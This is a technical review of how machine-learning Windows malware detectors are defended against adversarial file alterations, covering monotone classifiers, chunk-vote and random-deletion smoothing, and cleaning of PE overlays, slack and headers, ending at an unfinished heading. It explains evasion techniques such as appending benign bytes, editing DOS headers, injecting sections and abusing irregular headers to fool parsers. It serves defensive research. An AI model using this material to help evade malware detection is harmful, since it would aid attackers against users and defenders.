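Suppose a piece of malware passes as benign once its author appends text from an ordinary program. The text does not affect whether the file is harmful, so a detector that gives it weight has a design fault. Some researchers want to fix such faults directly, whether or not the altered file would look odd to an analyst. Gimenez and colleagues take this position on Windows malware, arguing that an attacker can change almost any static feature by bloating the file, so defenders should deal with evasion when they design the features.

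The two main proposals change the classifier. Monotone classifiers never lower the malware score when the attacker adds something, and smoothed classifiers limit how much any small part of a file can affect the verdict. A defender could also strip suspect regions from a file before scoring it, or preprocess the file with a secret key.

### Scores that additions cannot lower

A simple detector might add up weights for the features it finds in a program and flag any total of 2 or more. Code that encrypts files has a weight of +3, and support for printing has a weight of −2 because printing is more common in benign software. Malware that encrypts files scores 3, but if its author adds printing functions, it scores 1 and evades detection. A monotone version of this detector has no negative weights, so adding printing functions doesn't lower the score and the altered malware is still flagged.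 However, it also flags a legitimate backup program that encrypts files and can print, which the first detector would have allowed.

Gimenez and colleagues state a general condition for robustness. Let *M* be the set of transformations available to an attacker, and suppose the detector flags a program *P* when *f*(φ(*P*)) ≥ τ, where φ extracts the features, *f* computes a score and τ is the threshold. The detector is robust if no sequence of transformations from *M* can turn a flagged program into one that it passes. This is guaranteed if no transformation in *M* lowers any feature and *f* never falls when features rise. Any altered program *P*′ then satisfies φ(*P*′) ≥ φ(*P*) in every feature, so *f*(φ(*P*′)) ≥ *f*(φ(*P*)) ≥ τ, and the detector still flags it however much the attacker adds.

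The requirement on features is the harder one to meet. A count of imported functions meets it if attackers can add imports but not remove them. EMBER's byte frequencies don't meet it because they are shares of the whole file, so adding bytes of one value lowers the shares of all the others. A monotone classifier built on such features is therefore not guaranteed to withstand added content. Gimenez and colleagues ran eight automated attacks on 200 malware samples that each model had detected, and measured robustness as the share of samples that the model still detected under every attack. On EMBER features, making a neural network monotone reduced its robustness from 82.0% to 71.5%.

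They also chose 40 features by hand that an attacker without the source code would find hard to reduce, such as the number of sections. On these features, no attack evaded their monotone network, but its AUC was only 69.0%. (The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random malicious file above a random benign one, so random guessing gives 50%.) An unrestricted network on the same 40 features also resisted every attack, and its AUC was 89.9%. The choice of features therefore accounts for the measured robustness. The monotone network's AUC is about 21 points lower, but it has a guarantee against additions that nobody has tried yet.

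An earlier design applied the same idea to raw bytes. MalConv keeps each filter's maximum response, which appended bytes can raise but hardly ever lower. If the final layer has no negative weights, they can't make the file look more benign. *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports 88.36% accuracy for this non-negative version, against 98.61% for ordinary MalConv. Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, explain that the restricted model can't use evidence that a program is benign. However, they call the loss slight and report that they could not reproduce the original results, so the ten-point gap may partly reflect how the non-negative version was trained.

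### ERDALT

Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse result, that any robust detector can be written as a function *g* that transforms the features, followed by a monotone function. Because *g* could simply be the robust detector's own score, the theorem guarantees that a suitable *g* exists but doesn't help anyone find it. It does suggest training the two parts together, as their framework ERDALT (Empirically Robust by Design with Adversarial Linear Transformation) does.

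The first part, the preprocessing function, is a layer *L* that computes weighted sums of the features and does not clean the file itself. A monotone network turns the output of *L* into a score. Training ERDALT requires malware samples both before and after alteration. The difference between their feature vectors, δ = φ(*T*(*P*)) − φ(*P*), is the change made by the alteration *T*, and training penalises *L* whenever *L*(δ) has a negative entry.

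Suppose an attacker replaces one system call with an equivalent one. The count of the first call falls by one and the count of the second rises by one, so the first count is unsafe for a monotone classifier. Their sum does not change, and *L* can learn to use the sum. Because *L* is linear, the effects of several alterations add up:

*L*(δ₁ + … + δₙ) = *L*(δ₁) + … + *L*(δₙ) ≥ 0.

If *L* handles each alteration separately, it also handles any number of them in any combination.

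The argument assumes that there are finitely many possible δ and that all of them are available in training. But the same alteration can have different effects on different programs. For example, adding a given block of text changes the byte frequencies of a small file much more than those of a large one. An attacker may also invent an alteration that is not in the training data. Gimenez and colleagues therefore describe ERDALT as empirically robust but not certified.

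They tested each defence on 1,033 altered examples and measured ordinary detection on 55,000 malicious and 4,611 benign files. The table shows the main results on EMBER features.

| Model | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, no defence | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Neural network with the linear layer only | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | 85.5% | 100% |
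| Gradient-boosted trees, no defence | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Gradient-boosted trees, adversarial training | 97.6% | about 95% |
| Random forest without the fragile features | 95.2% | 100% |

ERDALT improves on the undefended neural network in both columns, but the best undefended model has an AUC 4.5 points higher. The ordinary random forest in the last row is a bigger problem for ERDALT, because it did better on both measures. Gimenez and colleagues trained it only on features that none of the example attacks had lowered. This result supports the view that detectors should ignore fragile features, but it gives little reason to prefer ERDALT's way of doing so.

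A measured robustness of 100% on 200 samples is compatible with a true failure rate of 1% or 2%. AUC averages over all thresholds, so it does not show how many malicious files a model catches at a very low false positive rate.

### Voting by chunks

Randomized smoothing instead classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes the majority label, so a small change to the input affects the result only slightly. De-randomized smoothing replaces the random copies with a fixed set of pieces of the input. The vote is then the same every time, and the defender can sometimes produce a certificate, which is a proof that no alteration of a stated kind and size would change the label. Researchers first developed this method for images on which an attacker might place a patch, and Saha et al. and Gibert et al. adapted it to Windows programs.

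Gibert and colleagues train a classifier on short chunks of bytes, for example 512 bytes long, each taken from a random place in a training file and given the whole file's label, malicious or benign. To judge a new file, they first pad its headers and sections with zeros so that each fills a whole number of chunks. Otherwise, bytes inserted near the start would shift everything after them and change every later chunk. They then cut the file into chunks that do not overlap, classify each one separately and take the majority vote, counting a tie as malicious.

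Suppose a malicious program has 40 chunks, of which the classifier labels 31 malicious and 9 benign. To be safe, the certificate assumes that an attacker can make any chunk they touch vote benign. Changing an existing malicious chunk takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin of 22 shrinks by two. After *k* such changes, the vote is 31 − *k* to 9 + *k*, and the program is still flagged if

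31 − *k* ≥ 9 + *k*, which means *k* ≤ 11.

If the vote starts at 31 malicious to 9 benign, changing eleven malicious votes to benign produces a 20–20 tie, which counts as malicious, and changing a twelfth makes it 19–21. Adding a chunk that votes benign leaves the 31 malicious votes in place, so it shrinks the margin by one instead of two. After *a* additions the vote is 31 to 9 + *a*, and the verdict stays malicious for up to 22 additions.

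Gibert and colleagues' rules give the same numbers. With *n*ₘ malicious and *n*_b benign votes, they certify a malicious verdict against Δ changed chunks if *n*ₘ ≥ *n*_b + 2Δ, and against insertions if *n*ₘ ≥ *n*_b + Δ. Saha and colleagues require *n*ₘ to exceed *n*_b + 2Δ, so their rule certifies 10 changed chunks but not 11.

An attacker's changes can begin in the middle of a chunk, so a block of *p* consecutive altered bytes can touch up to ⌈*p*/*z*⌉ + 1 chunks of size *z*, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 512-byte chunks, the example program's verdict is certified against any overwritten block of up to 5,120 bytes.

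For insertions, Gibert and colleagues use the same formula for Δ, counting ⌈*p*/*z*⌉ new chunks and one existing chunk that the inserted bytes also touch. Their proof contains a small error, because it assumes that changing the existing chunk reduces the margin by at most one, when it can reduce it by two. If an attacker changes one malicious chunk and adds 21 new chunks, Δ is 22 and the rule certifies the verdict, but the vote could still go 30–31 against it. The margin has to be at least ⌈*p*/*z*⌉ + 2. For the example program, this lowers the certified insertion from 10,752 bytes to 10,240. This reduction of one chunk matters little in a large file but could matter in one with only a handful of chunks.

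### How much the vote protects

Certified accuracy is the share of files that a model labels correctly and whose labels the certificate guarantees. Gibert and colleagues report the following figures for MalConv with 512-byte chunks. The figures for insertions rely on the uncorrected rule.

| Size of the alteration, relative to the original file | Overwriting | Inserting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.49% | 94.94% |
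| 20% | 88.21% | 93.68% |
| 40% | 62.49% | 88.49% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.57% |
| 90% | not reported | 43.06% |
| 100% | not reported | 0% |

The drop to zero follows from majority voting. Even if every original chunk votes malicious, an attacker can tie the vote by adding as many benign chunks, and the allowance for a touched chunk then rules out a guarantee. Gibert and colleagues acknowledge that a payload as large as the original file lowers detection sharply. The vote therefore still depends on what an attacker adds, though it forces the attacker to add more. For the example program, which is about 20 kilobytes, adding less than 12 kilobytes is enough to remove the malicious verdict.

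A detector could instead flag any file with at least, say, 20 chunks classified as malicious. This rule would be monotone, since adding chunks could never lower the count, but it would also flag large benign programs. A benign one-megabyte file has about 2,000 chunks of 512 bytes, so if the classifier mislabels 5% of benign chunks, it will label about 100 of them malicious. A majority vote avoids these false alarms by also counting the chunks classified as benign, but this lets an attacker evade detection by adding benign chunks.

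In 2024, Gibert and colleagues compared chunk voting with an undefended MalConv and with RS-Del, a defence that deletes bytes at random. They altered 500 malicious programs with a search algorithm that kept whichever additions lowered the model's score. The table gives the share of programs that each detector still flagged.

| Alteration | Undefended MalConv | Random deletion | Chunk voting |
|---|---|---|---|
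| None | 94.20% | 97.80% | 96.80% |
| 10,000 bytes at the end and in unused space | 85.00% | 73.80% | 95.80% |
| 4,096 bytes between the headers and first section | 35.60% | 77.20% | 96.60% |
| Ten sections taken from benign programs | 26.20% | 91.80% | 96.20% |
| Enlarged gaps between sections | 22.20% | 68.60% | 96.00% |
| Combined attack | 33.00% | 66.00% | 85.20% |

Chunk voting performs much better than random deletion, but the comparison is unfair because Gibert and colleagues deleted 3% of the bytes, whereas RS-Del's designers tested rates from 90% to 99.9%. Those rates included 97%, which leaves 3% of the bytes, so somebody may have confused the share deleted with the share kept. Chunk voting's advantage over undefended models also varies. MalConvGCT, a later relative of MalConv, detected 93.80% of the programs with ten benign sections when undefended, 93.00% with a vote over 2,048-byte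 chunks, and 94.60% with smaller chunks.

The loss of accuracy in ordinary detection also depends on the model. Chunk voting reduced MalConv's test accuracy from 96.96% to 96.06% and that of another network, AvastConv, from 98.69% to 96.24%. On the validation files, AvastConv's accuracy fell much further, from 98.43% to 86.89%. The version by Saha and colleagues lost less than half a point, reaching 98.18%, but its certified accuracy was at most 53.97%.

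Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction*, say that smoothing multiplies computation by 4 to 22, which they consider too much for companies that scan millions of files a day. In Gibert and colleagues' timings, chunk voting raised MalConv's time per file on an ordinary processor from 0.013 to 0.054 seconds. That is about four times as long, but far less than the eight seconds that emulation takes in a system like OBELISK.

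### What a single chunk can't show

A classifier that reads 512 bytes at a time can't compare a program's headers with its code or detect how its sections fit together. Gibert and colleagues accept that this loses information, and their classifiers were less accurate on single chunks than the vote was on whole files. They also see an advantage, since models that read the whole file tend to rely on peculiarities of the headers that have little to do with whether a file is malicious. The votes can also show an analyst which parts of a file look malicious.

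The lack of context does more damage when malicious code makes up only a small part of a program. If an attacker hides malicious code in ten of a legitimate installer's 200 chunks, the vote is 190 to 10 for benign even when the classifier labels every chunk correctly. The malware goes undetected without any attempt to fool the model, and there is no malicious verdict to certify. A detector that analyzed the whole file might flag the code as out of place in an installer.

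### Deleting bytes at random

Chunk certificates cover only a few blocks of altered bytes. A chunk counts as lost if even one of its bytes changes, so an attacker can exceed the example program's certificate by changing a single byte in each of 12 malicious chunks. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, object that many published attacks make scattered changes of this kind. Their method certifies against a limited number of byte insertions, deletions and substitutions anywhere in the file.

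RS-Del deletes each byte with probability *p*, classifies what remains, repeats this on the order of a thousand times and takes the majority. Suppose an attacker has altered *r* bytes. With probability *p*ʳ, the deletions remove all of them, and the classifier then sees exactly what it could have seen before the alteration. The attack can therefore lower the share of malicious votes, μ, by at most 1 − *p*ʳ. The malicious verdict is safe as long as

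μ − (1 − *p*ʳ) ≥ ½.

Even when every vote is malicious (μ = 1), this requires *p*ʳ ≥ ½. If the method deletes 99.5% of the bytes, *r* can be at most 138. Huang and colleagues report a median of 137, so a better classifier would hardly help, and a much higher median under this formula requires more deletion. At 99.9%, the median rises to 688 bytes, but accuracy falls to 83.7%, compared with 96.5% at the lower rate and 98.9% with no defence. On a second dataset, accuracy fell to 86.9% at a deletion rate of 99%. By making the model more likely to call a file malicious, Huang and colleagues raised the median for malware to as much as 582 bytes without losing accuracy.

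Gibert and colleagues point out that these numbers are small next to the thousands of bytes that attackers commonly add. Huang and colleagues respond by comparing RS-Del with YARA, a widely used tool that searches files for hand-written patterns. In their sample, 83% of YARA's matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an edit too small to change many of RS-Del's verdicts would prevent most of those matches. RS-Del's guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, because the defender has to estimate μ from a sample of deletions.

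### A certificate for features

A proposal from April 2026 smooths EMBER features instead of bytes. Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, divide the features into groups of about 50. For each copy of a file's feature vector, they set a random fifth of the groups to zero and add random noise to a tenth of the remaining features. They classify 50 copies and take the majority. If *q* is a cautious lower estimate of the winning label's share, they claim that no change to the feature vector smaller than

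*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*q*)

can alter the verdict. Here σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In their example, 90 of 100 copies vote malicious and σ is 0.3, which makes *q* about 0.78 and *R* about 0.23.

This formula comes from a proof in which every input value receives noise. Giri and colleagues' method leaves any one feature unchanged in about 72% of the copies, so the proof does not apply. Suppose a classifier relies on a single feature whose value is just below the point where the label changes to benign. The classifier labels nearly all copies malicious, so the formula gives a radius well above zero. But a tiny increase in that feature would change the label of about 72% of the copies to benign and reverse the overall verdict. The method as described therefore doesn't support the guarantee claimed for it.

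The radius would also be hard to use because it measures distance between feature vectors. If the features keep their usual units, appending one byte changes the file-size feature by 1, which is more than the radius of 0.23.

The test results don't show much need for the defence either. Giri and colleagues ran malware through a metamorphic engine, which rewrites a program's code without changing what it does. The undefended model still detected 99.80% of the rewritten programs, and the smoothed model 99.86%. The smoothed model did much better only when they also disturbed the feature vectors directly. With 40% of the feature groups disturbed, the undefended model detected 84.14% and the smoothed model 99.60%, but a working program with those features may not exist.

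### Packing

Packing falls outside all of these guarantees. It changes nearly every byte of a program's code, far more than any of the byte certificates allow. It also leaves the chunk classifier with compressed or encrypted data, which looks much the same whether or not the original program was harmful. The guarantee for monotone classifiers fails because it requires that attackers can't reduce the number of visible imports, and packers usually hide most of a program's imports until it runs. Gimenez and colleagues assume that removing imports requires the source code, but a packer needs only the compiled program.

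## Whether overlay, slack-space and header changes can be removed from Windows programs

An attacker can alter a program without changing its code by adding data to parts of the file that Windows doesn't read. The program runs as before, but a defender can usually locate those parts from the file's headers and delete or ignore their contents. This works well for bytes appended to the end of the file and for the padding inside sections. Changes to header fields are harder to remove because many fields hold evidence about where a program came from. There is also no reliable way to remove a whole section that an attacker has added.

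### From the first byte to the section table

A PE file starts with a 64-byte DOS header. Windows needs only two parts of it: the letters MZ at the start and a four-byte number, beginning at byte 60, that gives the position of the PE header. After the DOS header comes the DOS stub, a tiny program that prints "This program cannot be run in DOS mode". Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adversarial EXEmples* that Windows reads the four-byte number and jumps straight to the PE header, so the other 58 bytes of the DOS header and the whole stub have no effect. The standard header and stub total 128 bytes. An attacker can rewrite 122 of them, and can add more editable bytes by moving the PE header further into the file.

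MalConv treats these 122 bytes like any others. EMBER also includes them in its byte frequencies and text statistics, but they hardly affect those in a program of ordinary size. Raw-byte models can be much more sensitive to small changes. Demetrio and colleagues evaded most of the classifiers they tested by enlarging the DOS region or opening a gap after the headers, which changed roughly 2% of a file's bytes.

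A cleaning tool can zero everything before the PE header except MZ and the pointer to that header, or the classifier can start reading at the PE header. Neither changes how the program runs on Windows. The main loss is a record of the build tools, which Microsoft's linker stores between the DOS stub and the PE header and which analysts use to connect related malware. According to OSDev Wiki, developers can replace the stub, and many older programs used this to bundle a DOS version with the Windows one. Zeroing the stub would destroy the DOS version, though few people would need it today.

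The PE header gives the type of processor, the number of sections and the time of creation in seconds since the start of 1970. The optional header follows, and every program needs it despite its name. It specifies where execution starts, how to lay the program out in memory and where to find items such as the list of imported functions. Many of these values go directly into EMBER's header features. Windows will run a program with a false creation time, so an attacker can change that feature to almost anything.

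It is less clear which other fields an attacker can change. *Burning the Adversarial Bridges* (Abusnaina, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists the number of sections and the program's size in memory among values that don't contribute to how a program works. This is too broad, because Windows uses the number of sections to read the section table. *Lost in the Loader* (Nisi, Graziano and colleagues, 2021) found that Windows 7 won't load a program whose stated size in memory is too small to reach the end of that table.

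Nisi and colleagues studied the decompiled code that Windows XP, 7 and 10 use to load programs, and wrote down every check as a formal rule. They found no check on the fields that, according to the format's specification, give the required version of the operating system. Windows does check the similar fields for the required version of its "subsystem", so a tool that reset both sets of fields as unused would be wrong about the subsystem version.

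The section table lists each section's name, its size and position both on disk and in memory, and its permissions. A tool can standardise the names, as in the earlier example, but it can't discard the sizes and positions, because it needs them to find everything that comes later in the file.

### Slack and overlay in a small program

According to Microsoft's documentation, a section's size on disk must be a multiple of the file alignment. This is often 512 bytes. The section's content rarely fits such a multiple exactly, so the compiler pads the end with zeros. These spare bytes are the slack, and an attacker can overwrite them without making the file longer.

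Suppose a 12,800-byte program has a last section that starts at byte 7,168, occupies 1,536 bytes on disk and has 1,300 bytes of content. The slack is 1,536 − 1,300 = 236 bytes. The section ends at 7,168 + 1,536 = 8,704, so the overlay is 12,800 − 8,704 = 4,096 bytes. An attacker who filled both would control 4,332 bytes, about a third of the file.

| Bytes, counting from 0 | What they hold | After cleaning |
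|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7,167 | Headers and earlier sections | The same, apart from any header fields that the tool resets |
| 7,168 to 8,467 | Content of the last section | The same |
| 8,468 to 8,703 | Slack | 236 zeros |
| 8,704 to 12,799 | Overlay | Nothing |

The cleaned file is 8,704 bytes long. The tool has to keep the 236 zeros because the section table still gives the section a size of 1,536 bytes, so a file that ended at byte 8,468 would be incomplete. Stevens (2023), in *Quick Tip For Artificially Inflated PE Files*, warns against removing such padding from a real program that someone had inflated to about a gigabyte so that many security tools would not process it. The overlay was 953 megabytes of zeros and the last section's padding was also zeros, so deleting all the zeros from the end could have cut into the section. The section table shows where the section ends and the overlay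 begins.

Cleaning the small program changes the input to both kinds of classifier. MalConv reads blocks of 500 bytes, so it gets 18 blocks instead of 26. The file size given to EMBER falls from 12,800 to 8,704 bytes, and the overlay no longer affects the byte frequencies or text statistics. If the malware had no overlay before the attack and had zeros in its slack, cleaning restores the original file exactly. If the malware had its own overlay, the tool would delete it from both the original and the altered version. Either way, *A*(*T*(*z*)) = *A*(*z*), as in the case described earlier, so the alteration can't change the verdict.

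The tool has to repeat the calculation for every section and also look for gaps. Attackers can open a gap between the headers and the first section, or between two sections, that no entry in the section table covers. Attacks using such gaps were among the most damaging to MalConv in Gibert and colleagues' experiment. Zeroing a gap removes what the attacker wrote there but leaves everything after it shifted, which may still affect a model that takes account of position. Demetrio and colleagues tested a neural network by Coull and others that tracks where patterns occur, and only attacks that moved content worked well against it. The tool can remove the shift by closing the gap or by passing the sections to the classifier back to back.

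### Deleting bytes or skipping them

A defender can have the feature-extraction software skip the overlay, slack and gaps and read only what the section table describes, instead of producing a new file. This avoids having to correct every pointer after a deletion. It also keeps the original available for other checks, including a look at the overlay, whose size or randomness may be suspicious.

Skipping has to be consistent across features, though. If the software leaves the overlay out of the byte frequencies but takes the file size from the disk, the classifier still receives a size of 12,800 bytes instead of 8,704, and the attacker still controls that feature. Zeroing slack also gives different byte frequencies from skipping it. In the example, zeroing leaves 236 bytes, or 2.7% of the cleaned file, that count towards the frequency of zero, while skipping leaves none. Either method works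 if the defender trains the classifier on files treated the same way.

Some classifiers skip bytes because they limit the length of their input. The network by Coull and others reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file, so it misses anything appended to a program longer than that. It also misses any malicious code past that point, because the limit applies whether or not Windows uses the bytes.

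As with Android apps, the defender cleans only a copy for the classifier, so mistakes can't break the user's software. Delivering the cleaned file to the user could stop an installer from finding the files it installs, and would invalidate many digital signatures. It would also achieve little, because malware still works after its decoy text is removed.

### Programs that use their own spare bytes

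According to a post at the SANS Internet Storm Center, Windows will "just ignore" the bytes it doesn't need to run a program. This is true of an ordinary overlay, but the program may still open its own file and read those bytes. Many installers consist of a small general-purpose program followed by a compressed archive of the files to install, often in the overlay. Self-extracting archives work the same way.

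Cutting the overlay from a copy of an installer leaves only the general-purpose program, which may be the same in every installer that a given tool produces. Suppose one company uses the tool to distribute accounting software and a criminal uses it to distribute malware. If the two installers differ only in their archives, cutting the overlays makes them identical, so the classifier must give both the same label and will either miss the malware or block the accounting software. Cleaning works against appended bytes because it makes files that differ only in their overlays identical, but that is a disadvantage here. Keeping the overlay may not help a static classifier much, since it can learn little about the archive's contents from compressed data. A better approach is to cut the overlay from one copy but also extract the archive and classify its contents separately.

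Digital signatures are another exception. A signed program's signature normally sits after the last section, and the certificate table entry in the optional header gives its position. A tool that deletes everything after the last section therefore deletes the signature. Even if the tool keeps those bytes, rewriting the DOS stub or a header field would normally make the signature invalid, because it covers nearly all of the rest of the file.

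The defender should therefore check the signature on the original and pass the result to the classifier as a separate input. The check must confirm that the signature is valid for this file, not just that one is present. Nisi and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Kim and others in which some antivirus products failed to analyse malicious files that carried a signature copied from a benign program. Many of the engines didn't scan signed programs, to save time.

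Slack seems safer to erase, but a program can use it. Windows assigns memory in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. The last section of the example program needs 1,300 bytes but gets a whole page, and the 236 slack bytes can be loaded into that page, where the program's code can read them. An unusual program could keep data there, and malware could keep code there. Zeroing the slack in the classifier's copy would then hide that code from the classifier. The amount is small in this example, but many sections have slack, and a large program can have much more of it. There seem to be no published counts of how often legitimate software uses its slack, so a careful defender would examine the slack separately before erasing it.

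### Sections that an attacker adds

An added section has an entry in the section table, and Windows loads it into memory with the others. Its bytes are in neither the slack nor the overlay, so none of the steps described so far will remove it. It can have an ordinary name and hold content from a real program. It changes the section features in EMBER, such as the number and sizes of sections, as well as the byte frequencies and text statistics.

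A tool can safely delete the section only if the program never uses it. A program may calculate an address while running and read a section that no instruction refers to directly, so the lack of a visible reference is weak evidence that the section is unused. Abusnaina and colleagues conclude that finding an injected section requires either running the program or deeply analysing how code and data move through it, and that both are too slow for a scanner on a user's computer.

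They recommend changing the features instead. Their detector computes features for each section separately, with the aim that adding a section *P* to a program *X* gives

*f*(*X* ∪ *P*) = *f*(*X*) ∪ *f*(*P*).

The added section contributes its own features without changing those of the existing sections, whereas it does change EMBER's byte frequencies. Separate features are not enough, since a classifier could still treat the benign-looking section as evidence that the file is benign. Abusnaina and colleagues therefore constrain part of the model so that such evidence cannot lower the score, much as monotone classifiers do.

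### When Windows and the tool read a file differently

A cleaning tool parses the headers to decide which parts of a file are unused, and it can be wrong if Windows parses them differently. This is a bigger problem than installers or signatures because an attacker can choose the headers.

Overlay removal can do the most damage when a program's section alignment, the spacing of its sections in memory, is smaller than the normal minimum of one page. Nisi and colleagues found that Windows XP, 7 and 10 then copy the entire file into memory unchanged, whatever the section table contains. The bytes after the last section are therefore loaded too, and may include code that runs. The antivirus program ClamAV, the pattern-matching tool YARA and the reverse-engineering tool radare2 all relied on the section table anyway. A cleaning tool that did the same would cut off part of the working program, possibly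 the malicious part, before the file reached the classifier.

Windows versions also load programs differently. For ordinary programs, Windows 7 and 10 copy the headers into memory only up to the length stated in the file, whereas Windows XP copies up to 4 kilobytes from the start of the file. Some bytes just after the headers may therefore be in memory on one version and not on another. Windows 7 also rejects a program that asks to be loaded at address zero, while Windows XP and 10 accept it. Nisi and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct way to parse a PE file, and that analysis tools should let the user choose which Windows version to imitate. A cleaning tool could be more cautious and keep every byte that any supported version would load.

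Their account of Windows appears reliable. They used their rules to generate 172 unusual programs that Windows should accept, and all of them ran on the version they were made for. They also predicted which of 2,543 legitimate files from a software repository would fail to run on each version. Every file they expected to fail did, mostly because it required a newer Windows or a different kind of processor.

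The same collection suggests that a defender can treat these odd headers as a special case. Only three of the 2,543 files had any of the irregularities, and all three contained data but no code. None had a small section alignment that would affect loading. But even when a survey of this size finds no examples, the true share could be as high as about 0.12%, at 95% confidence. A vendor that aims for false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of benign files couldn't label every such file malicious on this evidence. It could instead leave those files uncleaned and send them to an emulator.

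Malware does use such headers, though not often. Nisi and colleagues monitored new uploads to VirusTotal for twelve days in October 2020, when the site was receiving around 3 million Windows programs a week, and found 467 files with at least one irregularity. At least 20 products flagged 73% of them. But 59 of the 301 files with a small section alignment had fewer than five detections, and the detection counts alone don't show whether those files were harmless or had evaded detection. Another 77 files had more sections than ClamAV's limit of 96, and many of those that Nisi and colleagues inspected had exactly 97, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

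A tool can't clean a file it can't parse. Passing the uncleaned file to a classifier trained on cleaned ones would be a poor choice, since an attacker could then avoid cleaning by making the file hard to parse.

### Detection before and after cleaning

Few researchers have measured how cleaning affects detection. The most detailed comparison comes from Abusnaina and colleagues, who collected 9,000 malicious programs from 2017 to 2020 and 8,817 benign ones. They trained their models on 6,000 of each and tested them on the 3,000 malicious programs from 2020 and the remaining 2,817 benign ones. They then stripped information from the test malware's headers, appended bytes from Windows system files, filled the slack space with random values, or added benign sections until the program had ten.

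For each kind of feature, they trained one model on uncleaned files and others on cleaned files. The table shows the share of malware that the EMBER-based models detected, with the threshold set to flag 1% of benign files.

| Cleaning before training and testing | Unaltered malware | Stripped headers | Appended bytes | Random slack | Added sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.46% | 7.30% | 2.37% | 52.92% | 30.73% |
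| Overlay cut | 50.63% | 6.50% | 50.63% | 46.78% | 39.00% |
| Header and debugging information stripped | 33.20% | 33.20% | 0.20% | 35.65% | 17.78% |
| Slack zeroed | 52.98% | 5.63% | 1.00% | 50.88% | 27.25% |
| All three | 24.53% | 24.53% | 24.53% | 5.70% | 17.46% |

The detection rates are low partly because Abusnaina and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the malware and tested on files from a later year. They also had far fewer training files than Anderson and Roth.

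Cutting the overlay removes the effect of appended bytes here. Appended bytes reduce detection from 54.46% to 2.37% without cleaning. After cleaning, the rate is 50.63% whether or not the attacker appended anything, as expected if cleaning leaves the altered and original files identical. Cleaning also lowers detection of unaltered malware by about four percentage points, presumably because overlays contain some useful evidence.

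Whether cutting overlays is worth the lost detection depends on how many attackers append bytes. If a share *a* of malware has appended bytes of this kind, the model without cleaning detects 54.46 − 52.09*a* percent of all malware, and the model that always cuts overlays detects 50.63%. Cutting is better once *a* exceeds about 7%. The threshold for stripping headers is 45%, because stripping them lowers detection of unaltered malware by 21 points. For all three steps together, used only against appended bytes, the threshold is 57%. A vendor that expects a modest number of altered files would therefore cut the overlay and keep the header features, unless attackers adapt to that choice.

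The 21-point loss from stripping headers may be particular to this dataset. All the benign files came from standard Windows installations, so Microsoft supplied every one. Their headers and debugging information may share a style that lets a model recognise Microsoft's software rather than harmless software in general. Stripping would remove that shortcut, so part of the 21 points might be performance that a real product would never have had. The header test also favours the defender, because the attack deletes the same information as the cleaning step.

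The results for slack are less convincing. Random slack barely affects the EMBER model without cleaning, so cleaning has little to fix. With all three cleaning steps, the model should do equally well on malware with random slack and on unaltered malware, since cleaning fills the slack with zeros in both cases. Yet the table lists 5.70% for random slack and 24.53% for unaltered malware. Abusnaina and colleagues claim that resetting the slack eliminates this attack. The matching figures for their other models support this claim, but this EMBER figure doesn't. Either the cleaned files were not identical or the table contains an error.

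Cleaning had better results with MalConv and a model that turns each file into a grey image. With all three steps, MalConv's detection of unaltered malware fell from 46.93% to 40.75%, and the image model's from 52.17% to 45.46%. Appended bytes had reduced the image model's detection to 0.8%. They didn't reduce MalConv's, probably because Abusnaina and colleagues chose the bytes without using the model. An attacker who optimised them could do more damage.

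Adding sections remains the most effective attack after cleaning, but the authors' claim that preprocessing cannot mitigate it is stronger than their figures support. Cutting overlays raised detection of programs with added sections from 30.73% to 39.00% for the EMBER model and from 31.63% to 44.83% for the image model. This left the added sections in place, so the gain must have another cause. Retraining on files without overlays may have led the models to rely on different evidence. After all three steps, the detector that computes features for each section did best, with 51.33% on programs with added sections and 51.74% on unaltered ones.

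Abusnaina and colleagues also submitted files to five commercial engines, which they didn't name beside the results. Appended bytes reduced detection by up to 38%, and removing them restored it to about its earlier level. This is evidence that some products weren't already removing the overlay, at least in the versions that VirusTotal runs. Four of the five engines also detected more of the unaltered malware after cleaning. Abusnaina and colleagues attribute this to the removal of content that may have helped the malware evade detection. But stripping the headers alone also raised detection in four of the five, so the engines may have treated the stripped files as suspicious. Without the same test on cleaned benign files, we can't tell whether the engines became more accurate or just flagged more files.

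### A test on installers and signed programs

Most of the missing evidence concerns legitimate software. Files that come with Windows are a poor sample of programs that carry an archive in their overlay, and fixing the false positive rate at 1% for the whole benign set can hide a much higher rate among installers. The benign test set is also small. A 1% rate allows only about 28 false positives among its 2,817 files, so a few unusual files can shift the threshold and change the detection rate considerably.

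A better experiment would use at least 100,000 benign programs, with large separate groups of installers, self-extracting archives and signed software from many companies. The malware would include programs that use their own overlays. Researchers would test each malicious file in its original and altered forms, with and without cleaning, and would test each cleaning step alone before combining them. They would need one classifier trained on ordinary files and another trained on cleaned ones, because a vendor might add cleaning to an existing product without retraining its classifier.

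Researchers should report detection at a false positive rate of 0.1%, at which 100 benign files would be flagged, and the false alarms in each group at that threshold. They should also count the files that the tool couldn't parse and the altered files that became identical to their cleaned originals. Running the cleaned benign programs in an emulator would show how often the tool had deleted something the software needed, which detection rates don't measure. If cutting overlays restored detection without raising false alarms among installers or hiding malware in archives, vendors would have good reason to do it routinely. If it failed only on installers, vendors could extract the installers' archives first and still cut overlays from all other files.

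## Whether size, entropy and structure give alterations away

A defender who can't safely delete an added section may still be able to detect it. Added bytes change a file's size, mix of byte values and structure, all of which a short program can measure without running the file. These checks expose large or careless additions, but modest ones mostly stay within the range of ordinary software. Altered files are also probably so rare that even a fairly good check raises far more false alarms than correct ones.

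### Byte entropy

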